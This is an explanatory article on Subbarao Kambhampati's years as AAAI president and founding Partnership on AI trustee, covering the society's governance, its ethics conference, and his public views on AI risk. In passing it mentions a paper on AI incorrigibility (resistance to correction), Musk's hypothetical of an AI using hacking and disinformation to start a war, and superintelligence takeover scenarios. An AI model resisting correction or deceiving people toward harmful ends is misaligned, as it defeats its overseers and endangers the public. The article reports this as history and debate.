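# Subbarao Kambhampati as AAAI president and Partnership on AI board member

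## Which posts did Kambhampati hold, and what did AAAI do while he was president?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University. He works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. From 2016 to 2018 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs conferences and publishes AI Magazine. He also sat on the founding board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies announced in 2016 to study AI's effects on society and set out good practice.

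Kambhampati held both posts at a time when the public was paying attention to AI. Companies were spending heavily on machine learning, the White House was studying the technology, and people outside the field were asking how it would affect jobs, privacy and, in the longer run, human control. The Computer History Museum's *Subbarao Kambhampati*, a short biography from his time as president, mentions that he thought a lot about public perceptions of AI and its effects on society, alongside his work on planning.

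### How AAAI works

AAAI was founded in 1979, and its early presidents included Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, three founders of the field. Its purpose, under its bylaws, is to promote AI research and the responsible use of AI. It is a California nonprofit corporation with a US tax exemption, so it may not take sides in election campaigns or make attempts to influence legislation a substantial part of its activities. Its president can still advise officials and speak in public.

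The Executive Council governs AAAI. Under the current bylaws, it consists of four officers (president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer), twelve councilors elected by the members for three-year terms, and the chairs of six committees, who have no vote unless they hold one in another capacity. The council sets dues, creates and abolishes committees, and supervises the society's policies. It makes decisions by a majority of the councilors present at a valid meeting.

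AAAI's president is its principal executive officer. He presides over meetings of the members and the council, can call special meetings, picks the secretary-treasurer and the chairs of the standing committees subject to the council's approval, and signs contracts that the council has authorized. He can also set up a committee to study an issue if the other officers consent. He has a fair amount of freedom to start things, but he can finish few of them alone because he has only one of the council's sixteen votes. AAAI's actions between 2016 and 2018 were therefore not necessarily Kambhampati's own.

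AAAI members vote for a president-elect, who serves two years in that role, then automatically becomes president for two years and past president for two more. Student members cannot vote. During Kambhampati's term, AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (2017) reported that a nominating committee would choose two candidates for president-elect and eight for the four open council seats, members would vote in late spring, and the winners would take office in the summer. His presidency therefore ran from about mid-2016 to mid-2018.

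### His posts

AAAI's list of past officers shows Kambhampati as president for 2016–2018, between Thomas Dietterich (2014–2016) and Yolanda Gil (2018–2020). It also lists him as a councilor whose term expired in 2012. His dates as president-elect and past president follow from the fixed sequence of offices.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Program co-chair, AAAI conference |
| 2009–2012 | AAAI councilor |
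| 2013–2018 | Trustee, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) |
| 2014–2016 | AAAI president-elect |
| 2016 | Program chair, IJCAI |
| 2016–2018 | AAAI president |
| By February 2017 | Board member, Partnership on AI |
| 2018 | Steering committee, AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) |
| 2018–2020 | AAAI past president; chair of its Awards Committee by February 2020 |

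IJCAI is a general AI conference with its own board of trustees, separate from AAAI. Its 2016 meeting had human-aware AI as a special theme, according to *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019). Kambhampati uses the term for goal-directed systems that can work with people, and he returned to the subject in his presidential address in New Orleans in February 2018.

Kambhampati still had duties at AAAI after his presidency. AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (2020) lists him as past president and Awards Committee chair at the February 2020 conference in New York, where he, Gil and the incoming president, Bart Selman, presented the society's awards. Under the bylaws, the past president also heads the committees that choose AAAI's fellows and nominate candidates for office, as well as a board for long-range planning. By that rule, he would have led the nominations in 2020. Francesca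 Rossi became president-elect that year, counting back from the start of her presidency in 2022. Rossi, a researcher at IBM and the University of Padova, had by then done much of the visible work on AAAI's ethics conference.

### The society in February 2017

The fullest account of AAAI under Kambhampati comes from a business meeting he led on 8 February 2017, midway through his first year, at the annual conference in San Francisco. The meeting was also an open session for members. In the notice accompanying the recording, AAAI (2017) invited them to "help chart the future course and objectives of AAAI". In *AAAI 2017 Community Meeting and Business Meeting*, Kambhampati (2017) offered "mystery prizes" to anyone who raised a thoughtful issue, then presented the numbers.

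Attendance had reached 1,818, up 42% in a year. Attendance from the United States rose 36%, from 708 to 964 (the slide prints 27%, apparently from dividing by the wrong year). China's count rose 76%, from 156 to 275. Japan's nearly doubled, from 48 to 92, and South Korea's went from 15 to 68, while Britain's barely changed. The conference was becoming more international, though more than half of attendees still came from the United States.

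The Chinese figure might well have been far lower if AAAI had kept the conference's original dates, which overlapped with Chinese New Year. According to *China’s Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017), published in *The Atlantic* that month, AAAI had announced in 2016 that the next meeting would take place in New Orleans in late January. After noticing the clash, it moved the conference to San Francisco and pushed its dates back by a week. "Nobody would have put AAAI on Christmas day," Kambhampati told the magazine, adding that the organization had to "almost turn on a dime".

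Besides the scheduling mistake, he was describing a change in who does AI research. Researchers in China and the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted in 2017, even though about three and a half times as many Americans attended. He found the near-equal numbers surprising compared with three or four years before. He remembered that the first Chinese researchers he met at international meetings usually came from Tsinghua and Peking universities, but by 2017 he was seeing papers from all over China.

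It is hard to tell how much of the rescheduling was Kambhampati's own doing. The article dates the original announcement only to "last year", and he took office halfway through that year, so Dietterich may have handled some or all of it. Kambhampati himself attributed the rescheduling to "our organization". AAAI learned from the episode and, according to the same article, arranged for Chinese researchers to have a say in planning future meetings. One of the two program chairs Kambhampati announced for the 2019 conference was Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University.

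Kambhampati described AAAI as financially stable. In the latest year on his slide, the society took in $1.835 million and spent $1.79 million, leaving a surplus of $45,000. In each of the three years before that, it had spent roughly $100,000 more than it took in and had drawn on the earnings of its investments, which stood at $9.8 million. It had also just doubled its funding for student scholarships. These sums were small compared with what technology companies were spending on AI at the time, and they limited what a society like AAAI could attempt in public affairs.

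AAAI's membership was holding steady while its conference grew rapidly, which suggests that many newcomers saw no reason to join. Kambhampati particularly wanted more members from industry and from abroad. AAAI had begun to approach about 4,000 scientists who regularly contributed to its activities but weren't members. It also offered cheaper membership in countries with weak currencies if five local AI researchers formed a committee to translate AAAI's materials into local languages, distribute them, and report back on local interests and concerns.

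In his slide on policy and public outreach, Kambhampati described AAAI as "the prominent voice of the science of AI" and gave four examples of its work. AAAI had a seat on the board of the Partnership on AI, which he filled as one of twelve trustees. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with the China Computer Federation, a society for computer scientists, and had coordinated with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the office's study of the future of AI. It was also talking to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a much larger society covering all of computing, about joint work on AI and society. Elsewhere in the presentation, he mentioned plans for an "AI Hub" that would give AI a single public face.

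The slide doesn't say what the signed memorandum led to, or what "coordinated with" involved, which could be anything from a joint event to a few emails. But several of the plans did produce results later in the year, the talks with ACM most of all. Kambhampati had told members that the council wanted more local chapters, and on 2 June 2017 AAAI launched one for India at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. He gave a talk there on the rise of AI and the challenges of human-aware systems, and the chapter planned monthly talks, research schools and AI courses for schoolchildren. In July he gave a plenary talk on the same subject in Shenzhen at CCF-GAIR, a conference bearing the Chinese federation's initials (Kambhampati, 2017, *The Rise of AI*).

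### The first conference on AI, ethics and society

By the autumn of 2017, AAAI and ACM had announced a new conference. The notice in AI Magazine listed concerns about value alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values people hold), the handling of data and bias, regulation, and the loss of jobs to automation. It argued that computer scientists could not deal with these alone, so the conference would bring in ethicists, philosophers, economists, lawyers, historians and others to treat them "in a scientific context". Papers were due by the end of October. The notice named Francesca Rossi as the contact for further information.

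AIES took place in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018, overlapping the start of AAAI's main conference. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) names AAAI, ACM and ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGAI, as organizers. The sponsors included two nonprofits concerned with threats to humanity as a whole, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute. DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM's AI research division, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University, which hosted the opening night, were also sponsors.

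The organizers titled the opening panel, held for the public that night, "What will Artificial Intelligence bring?", with a subtitle promising a discussion of the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence. The description on AIES's *Panels* (2018) page repeats the original announcement's list of more immediate concerns and cites the need to give the public "scientifically sound and reliable information", but does not mention superhuman intelligence again. Kambhampati was not on the panel, which Brent Venable of Tulane moderated. The panelists were Paula Boddington of Oxford, Wendell Wallach of Yale, the Harvard economist Jason Furman, and one AI researcher, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin.

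The next two days had eight sessions of four papers each, with as much time for discussion as many conferences give to talks. Subjects ranged from text classifiers that treat some groups unfairly to the legal responsibility of software companies. The first session, on value alignment, included a paper by Ryan Carey on incorrigibility, meaning an AI system's resistance to correction by the people in charge of it. Another paper, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined the dangers of describing AI development as a race between nations. The program covered the concerns of both the general public and specialists in long-term risk, and two mainstream scientific societies had endorsed the conference.

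AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), in SIGAI's newsletter, points to a retrospective by Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who reported more than 300 registrations, a sold-out conference and a full auditorium for the public panel. Both men helped run the event and had papers in it, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat, but not the attendance. Kuipers found the atmosphere inspiring and compared it to that of his first IJCAI, in 1973, with papers "all over the place" and often little connection between them.

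Rossi was the contact for the announcement, one of four program chairs, and a member of the steering committee. She opened the conference with the other chairs, who were Furman for jobs, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for law, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price for philosophy. They chaired most of the paper sessions. Rossi was also one of three organizers of a AAAI symposium on ethics, safety and trustworthiness in AI, which the society scheduled at Stanford for the following month. In its annual report in AI Matters (2018), SIGAI also lists AIES among the conferences it "helped to found".

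Kambhampati's documented part was smaller. AIES's *Steering Committee* (2018) page lists five names, and his is the one followed by "AAAI", while Sven Koenig's is followed by "ACM SIGAI". He appears to have been there as the society's representative. He is not listed among the speakers or on the program committee that reviewed the papers. As president when AAAI entered the talks with ACM, he can fairly be credited with telling members about them a year before the conference opened and lending it the society's support through a seat on the steering committee.

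That committee's membership also makes it unlikely that AIES was one person's project. Four of the five members had recently sat on the AAAI council. Besides Kambhampati, they were Rossi and Koenig, who were councilors until 2016, and Vincent Conitzer, who was one until 2017.

### The code of ethics

AAAI also set ethical rules for the profession in these years. The AAAI Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct is adapted from ACM's code, and much of it would suit any computing professional, such as the duties to avoid harm, be honest about what a system can and cannot do, respect privacy, and not discriminate. A few clauses bear more directly on AI. Members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If a system's future risks cannot be reliably predicted, its makers should reassess it often as it develops in use, or not deploy it. Members should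 also respectfully correct misleading information about computing in public. A member who breaks the code can be suspended or expelled. A separate code covers behavior at AAAI conferences and lets AAAI representatives remove offenders.

The Executive Council adopted the professional code on 28 January 2019, after Kambhampati's term as president had ended. Gil had been president for about half a year by then.

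It is less clear whether the drafting began under him. AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (2018), from the December issue, mentions a draft "Code of Conduct" with consequences for several areas of law, including privacy and intellectual property, and recommends a review by a lawyer who specializes in nonprofits. Those two subjects fit the professional code better than the rules for conferences, although the name would suit either. The same item discusses training council members to talk to the media about AI. Its abstract does not give a date for these discussions or say who presided. They could have taken place in the autumn, under Gil, or before the summer, under Kambhampati, so there is no good reason to credit him with the draft. As past president, he still had a seat and a vote on the council that adopted the finished code.

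## What was his part in the Partnership on AI?

Kambhampati was one of the Partnership on AI's first twelve trustees. He joined the board four months after Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its London AI lab, DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the partnership on 28 September 2016.

In their press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said the new nonprofit would mainly help the public understand AI and work out best practices for the field. The founders would fund it, share its leadership with outsiders and publish its research under an open license. They did not intend it to lobby governments. They were already in talks with AAAI, where Kambhampati had been president for only a few months, but no source names the participants.

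The founders also had commercial reasons to want a calmer public. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the project was at least partly meant to defuse fears about AI, from lost jobs to robots ruling the earth. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, said he hoped it would "improve customer trust". The founders did not present the partnership as a substitute for regulation. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz said its research might help officials see where regulation would be appropriate, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016).

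### The tenets

Members of the Partnership share eight tenets. They promise, among other things, to listen to the public, support open research on AI's ethical and legal implications, protect people's privacy, and make AI systems understandable. They also oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Most of the verbs in the tenets are soft, such as "seek", "strive" and "work to".

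According to the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" these commitments. The page mentions no penalty for breaking them, no inspections and no way for an outsider to complain. AAAI's later code of ethics was stricter on paper, since the society can expel a member who breaks it. The Partnership had some control over who joined, because the board had to approve every application and companies made an annual contribution. Under the published rules, though, a company could join and remain a member without changing any of its products.

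### The board

The Partnership announced its first full board on 27 January 2017, in a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group*. The founders had planned ten seats, but Apple's arrival as a sixth founding company brought the number to twelve.

| Company trustees | Independent trustees |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado (Google/DeepMind) | Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
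| Tom Gruber (Apple) | Jason Furman (Peterson Institute for International Economics) |
| Ralf Herbrich (Amazon) | Subbarao Kambhampati (AAAI and Arizona State University) |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Yann LeCun (Facebook) | Carol Rose (American Civil Liberties Union) |
| Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |

All twelve board members had equal voting rights. The Partnership wanted a balance between corporate and nonprofit members, and a range of views it considered necessary for sound advice about AI's effects on society. Because the board was split evenly between companies and independents, neither side could outvote the other if decisions were made by simple majority with everyone present, and either side could block a proposal by voting together.

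The board was split between companies and nonprofits, which did not exactly separate AI developers from everyone else. Amodei counted as independent because OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but it was also an AI lab, so seven of the twelve trustees came from organizations that were building AI. AAAI had ties to both sides of the board. Rossi, who represented IBM, and Furman, an independent, both later helped run AAAI's ethics conference.

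The board's job was to set the Partnership's direction, oversee its activities and appoint an executive director to run it day to day. A separate steering committee would commission and evaluate projects. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a similar division today, in which the board approves the overall research and strategy but does not decide what individual projects conclude. This rule is meant to stop companies from suppressing findings that might cost them money. It also limits how much of the Partnership's published work can be attributed to any one board member, including Kambhampati.

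The Partnership's statement lists AAAI first among Kambhampati's affiliations, before his university. This fits what he told AAAI's members, that the board seat belonged to the society.

### What the Partnership did while he was a trustee

The trustees first met on 3 February 2017 in San Francisco. They later held a two-day retreat in Chicago, and in May the Partnership on AI announced the results along with 22 new members. These were eight companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony, and fourteen nonprofits, including UNICEF, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

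The Partnership organized its work under what it called thematic pillars. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) listed seven and described several as close to the principles that AI researchers had agreed on at Asilomar, California, earlier that year. The pillars included safety, fairness and transparency, jobs and the economy, collaboration between people and AI, effects on society, and uses of AI for the public good.

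The companies included collaboration between people and AI in their September 2016 announcement, before Kambhampati was on the board. It was also his research subject, but no source connects him with its selection as a pillar.

After the retreat, the board planned working groups to draw up best practices, a fellowship for people at civil society organizations, a best-paper award shared among conferences, and a series of "grand challenges" on long-term social problems. It was also looking for an executive director. The announcement presents these as decisions of the whole board and does not say who proposed what.

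Terah Lyons, who had helped run the White House initiative on the future of AI, became the Partnership's executive director in 2017. In April 2018, she told a House subcommittee that three working groups had begun by then, on labor, on fairness and transparency, and on AI in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transport (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons, 2018). Each group had one chair from a company and one from a nonprofit. More than 120 people from the member organizations were taking part.

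The other plans are harder to trace. The Partnership invited applications for a fellowship program in January 2019, according to the announcements listed in its *Workstream*, but this may not have been the fellowship for civil society that the board had in mind. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first ten years, mentions neither the best-paper award nor the grand challenges. The Partnership may have dropped them, or they may have been too minor to include.

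Lack of money does not seem to have held the Partnership back. In 2017 it took in $7.45 million, about four times AAAI's annual income, and spent only $828,000, according to the tax returns summarized in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. In 2018 it took in $10.2 million and spent about $3 million. For most of Kambhampati's time on the board, the Partnership was still hiring staff, recruiting members and setting up committees.

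In an interview for Arizona State University's *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges* (2017), Kambhampati said that AAAI and the Partnership were both trying to "get ahead of the curve" on how society might reorganize itself if machines did much of people's work. But he did not think AI experts or companies should settle this by themselves. He also drew on the Partnership's agenda when responding to Elon Musk's warnings about AI.

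### When he left

No source gives a date for Kambhampati's departure. He was still a trustee in July 2017, and a biography from October 2019 describes him as a former trustee. Lyons testified in April 2018 that AAAI was represented on the board, and he is the only person known to have represented it there.

The Partnership's announcements of new directors do not identify a successor to Kambhampati. *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (November 2018) records that Jerremy Holland took over Apple's seat from Gruber and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Facebook's from LeCun. The Partnership thanked the two departing men in that notice but did not mention Kambhampati. *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (May 2019) introduces Angela Glover Blackwell of the equality group PolicyLink and the roboticist Ayanna Howard but does not identify whom they replaced. Neither joined as AAAI's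 representative, so the society may have lost its place on the board when Kambhampati left.

The tax returns are a better clue. The 2017 return lists "Rao Kambhampati", Amodei and Mulligan as directors, and the 2018 return lists none of them. This seems to suggest that he left around the end of 2017, which is hard to reconcile with Lyons's testimony. But the 2017 return cannot be a simple list of people who served that year, because it includes Holland and Quiñonero Candela, whose appointments the Partnership announced only in November 2018, and leaves out Gruber and LeCun.

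The list looks more like the board as it stood when somebody filled in the form, probably in late 2018. It has exactly twelve directors, six from the companies and all six of the original independents. If the Partnership filled in the next return the same way, that return shows the board after three independents had left and before Blackwell and Howard joined. Kambhampati would then have left between about November 2018 and May 2019. These dates depend on a guess about how the Partnership filled in its returns, and a safer range is April 2018 to October 2019.

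Later descriptions of him don't narrow this down. ASU News' *ASU engineering professor elected as ACM Fellow* (December 2019) says he "is a founding director", but a founding director keeps that title after leaving the board.

### Did the companies dominate it?

As early as May 2017, when the nonprofits joined, Xconomy questioned how much influence they would have on issues where the companies' business interests were at stake.

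Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership in about 2019, hoping to help create ways of holding companies accountable for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020, complaining in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

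Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing an industry's practices takes time and that the Partnership had run programs for only two years. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (convincing fake images or videos made with AI). She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could do the most good.

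The reply lacked specifics, but a ban on facial recognition was a difficult issue for a body that worked by consensus. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, both well-known vendors of the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The Partnership published an explanation of how facial recognition worked, but it was never likely to get all four to agree on whether anyone should use it. It had taken a firmer position earlier, when it opposed the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial.

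Access Now probably joined after Kambhampati had left, so its letter is not direct evidence about the board he sat on. But the tenets and the even split date from his time. No source shows whether he defended them or tried to change them.

Later years offer more evidence of influence, though most of it comes from the Partnership itself. According to its timeline, Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations in 2022 for the treatment of workers who label and prepare data, and Meta cited its advice on responsible publication when releasing a language model. In 2024, sixteen organizations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and TikTok, reported on how they had applied its guidance on AI-generated media. These cases make Access Now's verdict look too sweeping for the Partnership's whole history, but all of them were voluntary, and none is a clear example of a company giving up a profitable product because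 the Partnership objected.

### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership is now considerably larger. Its 2024 tax return shows revenue of $9 million and spending of $8.4 million. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47% in 2025. That year it published guidance on involving the people whom AI affects, studied how companies disclose AI's risks, and contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also worked on detecting failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

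AAAI and all the founding companies are still on the list of partners. Access Now is not, and neither are Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two of the best-known nonprofits to join in 2017. The list may be incomplete, because it also omits Salesforce, whose head of ethics praises the Partnership elsewhere in the same report.

Horvitz and Sears, the board's first chair and vice chair, finished their terms in 2024, and the Partnership on AI has since announced the end of Rossi's term. In 2026 it appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, as chair.

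For its second decade, the Partnership plans a public tracker where organizations will report what they are doing to make AI responsible, and an annual assessment of whether those actions produce results. It says commitments need "evidence that they're being kept", which its original tenets did not require. Participation will still be voluntary.

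## What did he tell the public about AI's dangers, and who did he think should speak for AI?

Kambhampati took a position on both questions a year before he became president. On 29 July 2015, IJCAI held a panel called "Who Speaks for AI?", chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. The conference listing, IJCAI's *Panel 1* (2015), names five panelists other than Kambhampati, but Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Who Speaks for AI?*, count him as a sixth, so he was probably a late addition. That December, when he was AAAI's president-elect, they published his statement in SIGAI's newsletter with those of several other researchers.

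Famous scientists had recently been warning that AI could destroy humanity, and newspapers had given them a lot of space. Wooldridge thought these warnings were sincere but uninformed, and complained that the silence from AI's professional societies had been "deafening".

In *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, Kambhampati (2015) argued that AI researchers were reacting to the public debate when they should have been framing it. The title seems to play on George Lakoff's book on political language, *Don't Think of an Elephant!*, which argues that denying an idea keeps people thinking about it. Kambhampati said the press had swung with "whiplash inducing speed" from calling AI a disappointment to predicting that it would take over. He blamed outsiders and overexcited reporters for some of this, but also his own colleagues, because so much of the coverage of that year's IJCAI was about autonomous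 weapons. He wanted researchers to emphasize AI's benefits "rather than dwell merely on the possible safety and security issues", and he wanted AAAI to teach the public and policymakers about those benefits. This was part of the reason he and his colleagues had chosen human-aware AI as the theme of IJCAI 2016.

On policy, he thought AAAI's main job was "not so much to take positions on behalf of its membership" as to help members, lawmakers and the public debate every side of an issue, through forums in AI Magazine and at conferences. He borrowed a line from the American broadcaster Fred Friendly about making the "agony of decision making so intense that you can escape only by thinking".

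It is hard to follow both pieces of advice at once. Much of the debate in 2015 was about whether AI's benefits or its risks deserved more attention, so a society that sets out to publicize the benefits has taken a side. Kambhampati could have replied, correctly, that promoting one's own field is ordinary for a scientific society and quite different from asking governments to ban a weapon, but lawmakers might still trust such a society less to host the debate.

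### Should a scientific society take positions?

Barbara Grosz of Harvard made a stronger case for restraint than Kambhampati did. She argued in the same collection that members will disagree on almost any controversy about the use of AI, sometimes about facts outside their own expertise, so it would be irresponsible to present some members' view as the society's. She asked who would decide what the society thought, and how many members would have to dissent before an opinion was no longer the society's. Members who wanted political action, she said, could work with groups that exist to influence policy, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. Unlike Kambhampati, Grosz asked researchers to avoid exaggerating the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

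Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, took the opposite view. He accepted that a society might alienate some members or speak outside its expertise, but thought a careful, democratic procedure could reduce the first risk and common sense would mostly prevent the second. He cited as precedents the molecular biologists who restricted their own experiments on genetically modified infectious organisms in 1975 and the American Medical Association, which forbids its members to take part in executions. If researchers don't regulate themselves, Russell warned, legislators may do it for them. He added that the media pay little attention to individual scientists compared with politicians and celebrities, while a society can make itself heard. Because "inaction is a form of action", he argued, a society that stays neutral is still responsible for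 the predictable results.

Most of the others were somewhere in between. Wooldridge wanted societies to make factual statements about what AI can and cannot do, which he thought they could do without becoming political. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin suggested a spokesperson or committee that would survey members, answer the press and publish minority opinions. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, said that its officers already answered most questions from journalists and that the society should organize debates on contentious subjects.

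Grosz's objection is hard to answer when the question is whether to ban autonomous weapons. It is weaker against Wooldridge's proposal, since a society of AI researchers ought to be able to tell the public what AI can do. Kambhampati's statement did not cover the cases in between, such as a journalist asking AAAI's president whether AI might wipe out humanity, a question he had to answer two summers later.

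### His warnings and reassurances in 2017

In *ASU professor*, a June 2017 ASU News interview, Kambhampati said AI would do "a lot of good things" but would also change society, so people should watch for unintended consequences. He thought the former chess champion Garry Kasparov was too optimistic in expecting AI to free people for creative work. Kambhampati expected some professions to disappear, including well-paid ones. He predicted "many fewer radiologists" because machines were already better at reading X-rays, and he thought machines could also do much of the research that paralegals do. He saw no guarantee that new technology would create jobs as well as destroy them, as it had in the past.

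He also worried that AI would worsen existing problems, particularly bias, the concentration of wealth and social alienation. He saw all of this as a matter for society as a whole, but thought researchers could help by choosing to build systems that work with people instead of replacing them.

On 15 July, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave a much darker account to a meeting of US governors. He called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", according to *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017). Musk wanted regulators to act before anything went wrong, because he thought a company that slowed down alone would lose to its competitors. One of his examples was an AI system that uses hacking and disinformation to start a war and raise the value of defense investments.

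Kambhampati's response appeared in Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*. The reporter wrote that he, "like the majority of the A.I. community", believed Musk was being needlessly alarmist, but Kambhampati made no claim about a majority in the remarks quoted directly. He said that AI's effects on society need an open discussion, but that many of Musk's concerns were about "rather far-fetched, super-intelligence take-over scenarios". He had no argument against "a small set of people" studying such worries, even far-fetched ones, though he complained that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate.

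He was a little unfair to Musk. Musk's argument about competition would apply to any dangerous technology, and his example of a war started by disinformation does not obviously require a superintelligence. Inverse's headline included the words "Stop Saying Robots Will Kill Us All", which drew readers' attention back to killer robots, as Kambhampati had warned in the title of his 2015 statement.

### What the White House report said

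To support his case, Kambhampati cited the Obama administration's 2016 report on preparing for a future with AI. According to Inverse, he said the report neglected "the super-intelligence worries that seem to animate Mr. Musk" because they were not a valid concern. That claim is wrong, but it may be the reporter's misunderstanding, since only the words about Musk are in quotation marks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the long-term risks of AI, published long extracts from the White House report in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The extracts describe an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until they far surpass people. The report also mentions the possibility of human extinction, then concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House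 reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the same line when the report came out.

They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This was close to Kambhampati's own priorities, and it did not depend on superintelligence being far-fetched. His case would have been stronger if he had repeated this argument instead of suggesting that the subject had never come up.

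In a response submitted by Stephen Smith to the White House's 2016 request for comments, AAAI had also said that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it. It warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But it also asked for money to create a discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

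These are sensible policy positions, but they go further than hosting a debate. The government asked for comments between May and October 2016, around the time Kambhampati took over from Dietterich. Nothing connects him with the text.

### Was he right about what most researchers thought?

Kambhampati said on the podcast Voices in AI that AAAI had polled its elected fellows about when machines might reach human-level intelligence. He recorded the episode as AAAI's president, probably in August 2017. He said the median answer was "something like fifty to seventy-five years" and that some fellows expected it to take much longer. He did not say how many fellows had replied or how AAAI had worded the question.

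Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales got a similar result when he surveyed 300 leading AI researchers. Most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years, he told Scharping (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. The White House report cited a survey with much earlier dates, in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Most also believed that AI would eventually surpass humans. Estimates evidently varied by decades, but hardly anyone seems to have thought that superintelligence was imminent.

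These figures support Kambhampati on timing, but they are much weaker evidence about danger, because a researcher can expect human-level AI in 2070 and still fear it. Walsh himself called Musk's remarks alarmist, but partly because he trusted other researchers to work out the necessary safeguards in time. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, told Scharping that Musk's concerns were legitimate but probably decades away. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, was closer to Kambhampati and called the subject a distraction from jobs and weapons.

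Kambhampati also said on the podcast that people within technical AI more or less assumed that those who talked about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) were "a community full of crackpots", and mostly avoided the term. If researchers risked their reputations by discussing the subject, few of them would have studied it closely, and the majority's opinion would be weaker evidence than it looks.

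### Was he speaking for AAAI?

On military AI, Kambhampati said that he spoke only for himself. He told the podcast's host, Byron Reese, that existing weapons already had considerable autonomy and often acted too fast for human control to mean much. He worried about "stupid autonomy" and was much less concerned about adding intelligence to it. He knew that the subject divided AI researchers, so the disclaimer is consistent with what he had said in 2015.

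He gave no such disclaimer when he talked about superintelligence. He reminded Reese that he was AAAI's president, described the poll of fellows, and called the fascination with robots taking over "a huge distraction". Reporting the poll was well within the role he had described, since people need to know what experts think to have an informed debate. But calling the subject a distraction was a judgment about what society should pay attention to, and some prominent AAAI members disagreed with it.

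This was a small inconsistency. AAAI's officers were expected to answer journalists, and a president who refused to comment on Musk would have left the public discussion to celebrities, a problem Wooldridge and Russell had both complained about. But Kambhampati could have mentioned, as Stone had suggested, that a minority of serious researchers disagreed. AAAI came closer to his 2015 ideal the following February, when its new ethics conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence.

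### The case for worrying early

Russell was the best known of that minority. At IJCAI 2013 in Beijing he organized and chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, describes it as a panel on AI ethics, a label Russell resisted. In June 2015 he debated whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. The speakers also discussed value alignment, according to Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*.

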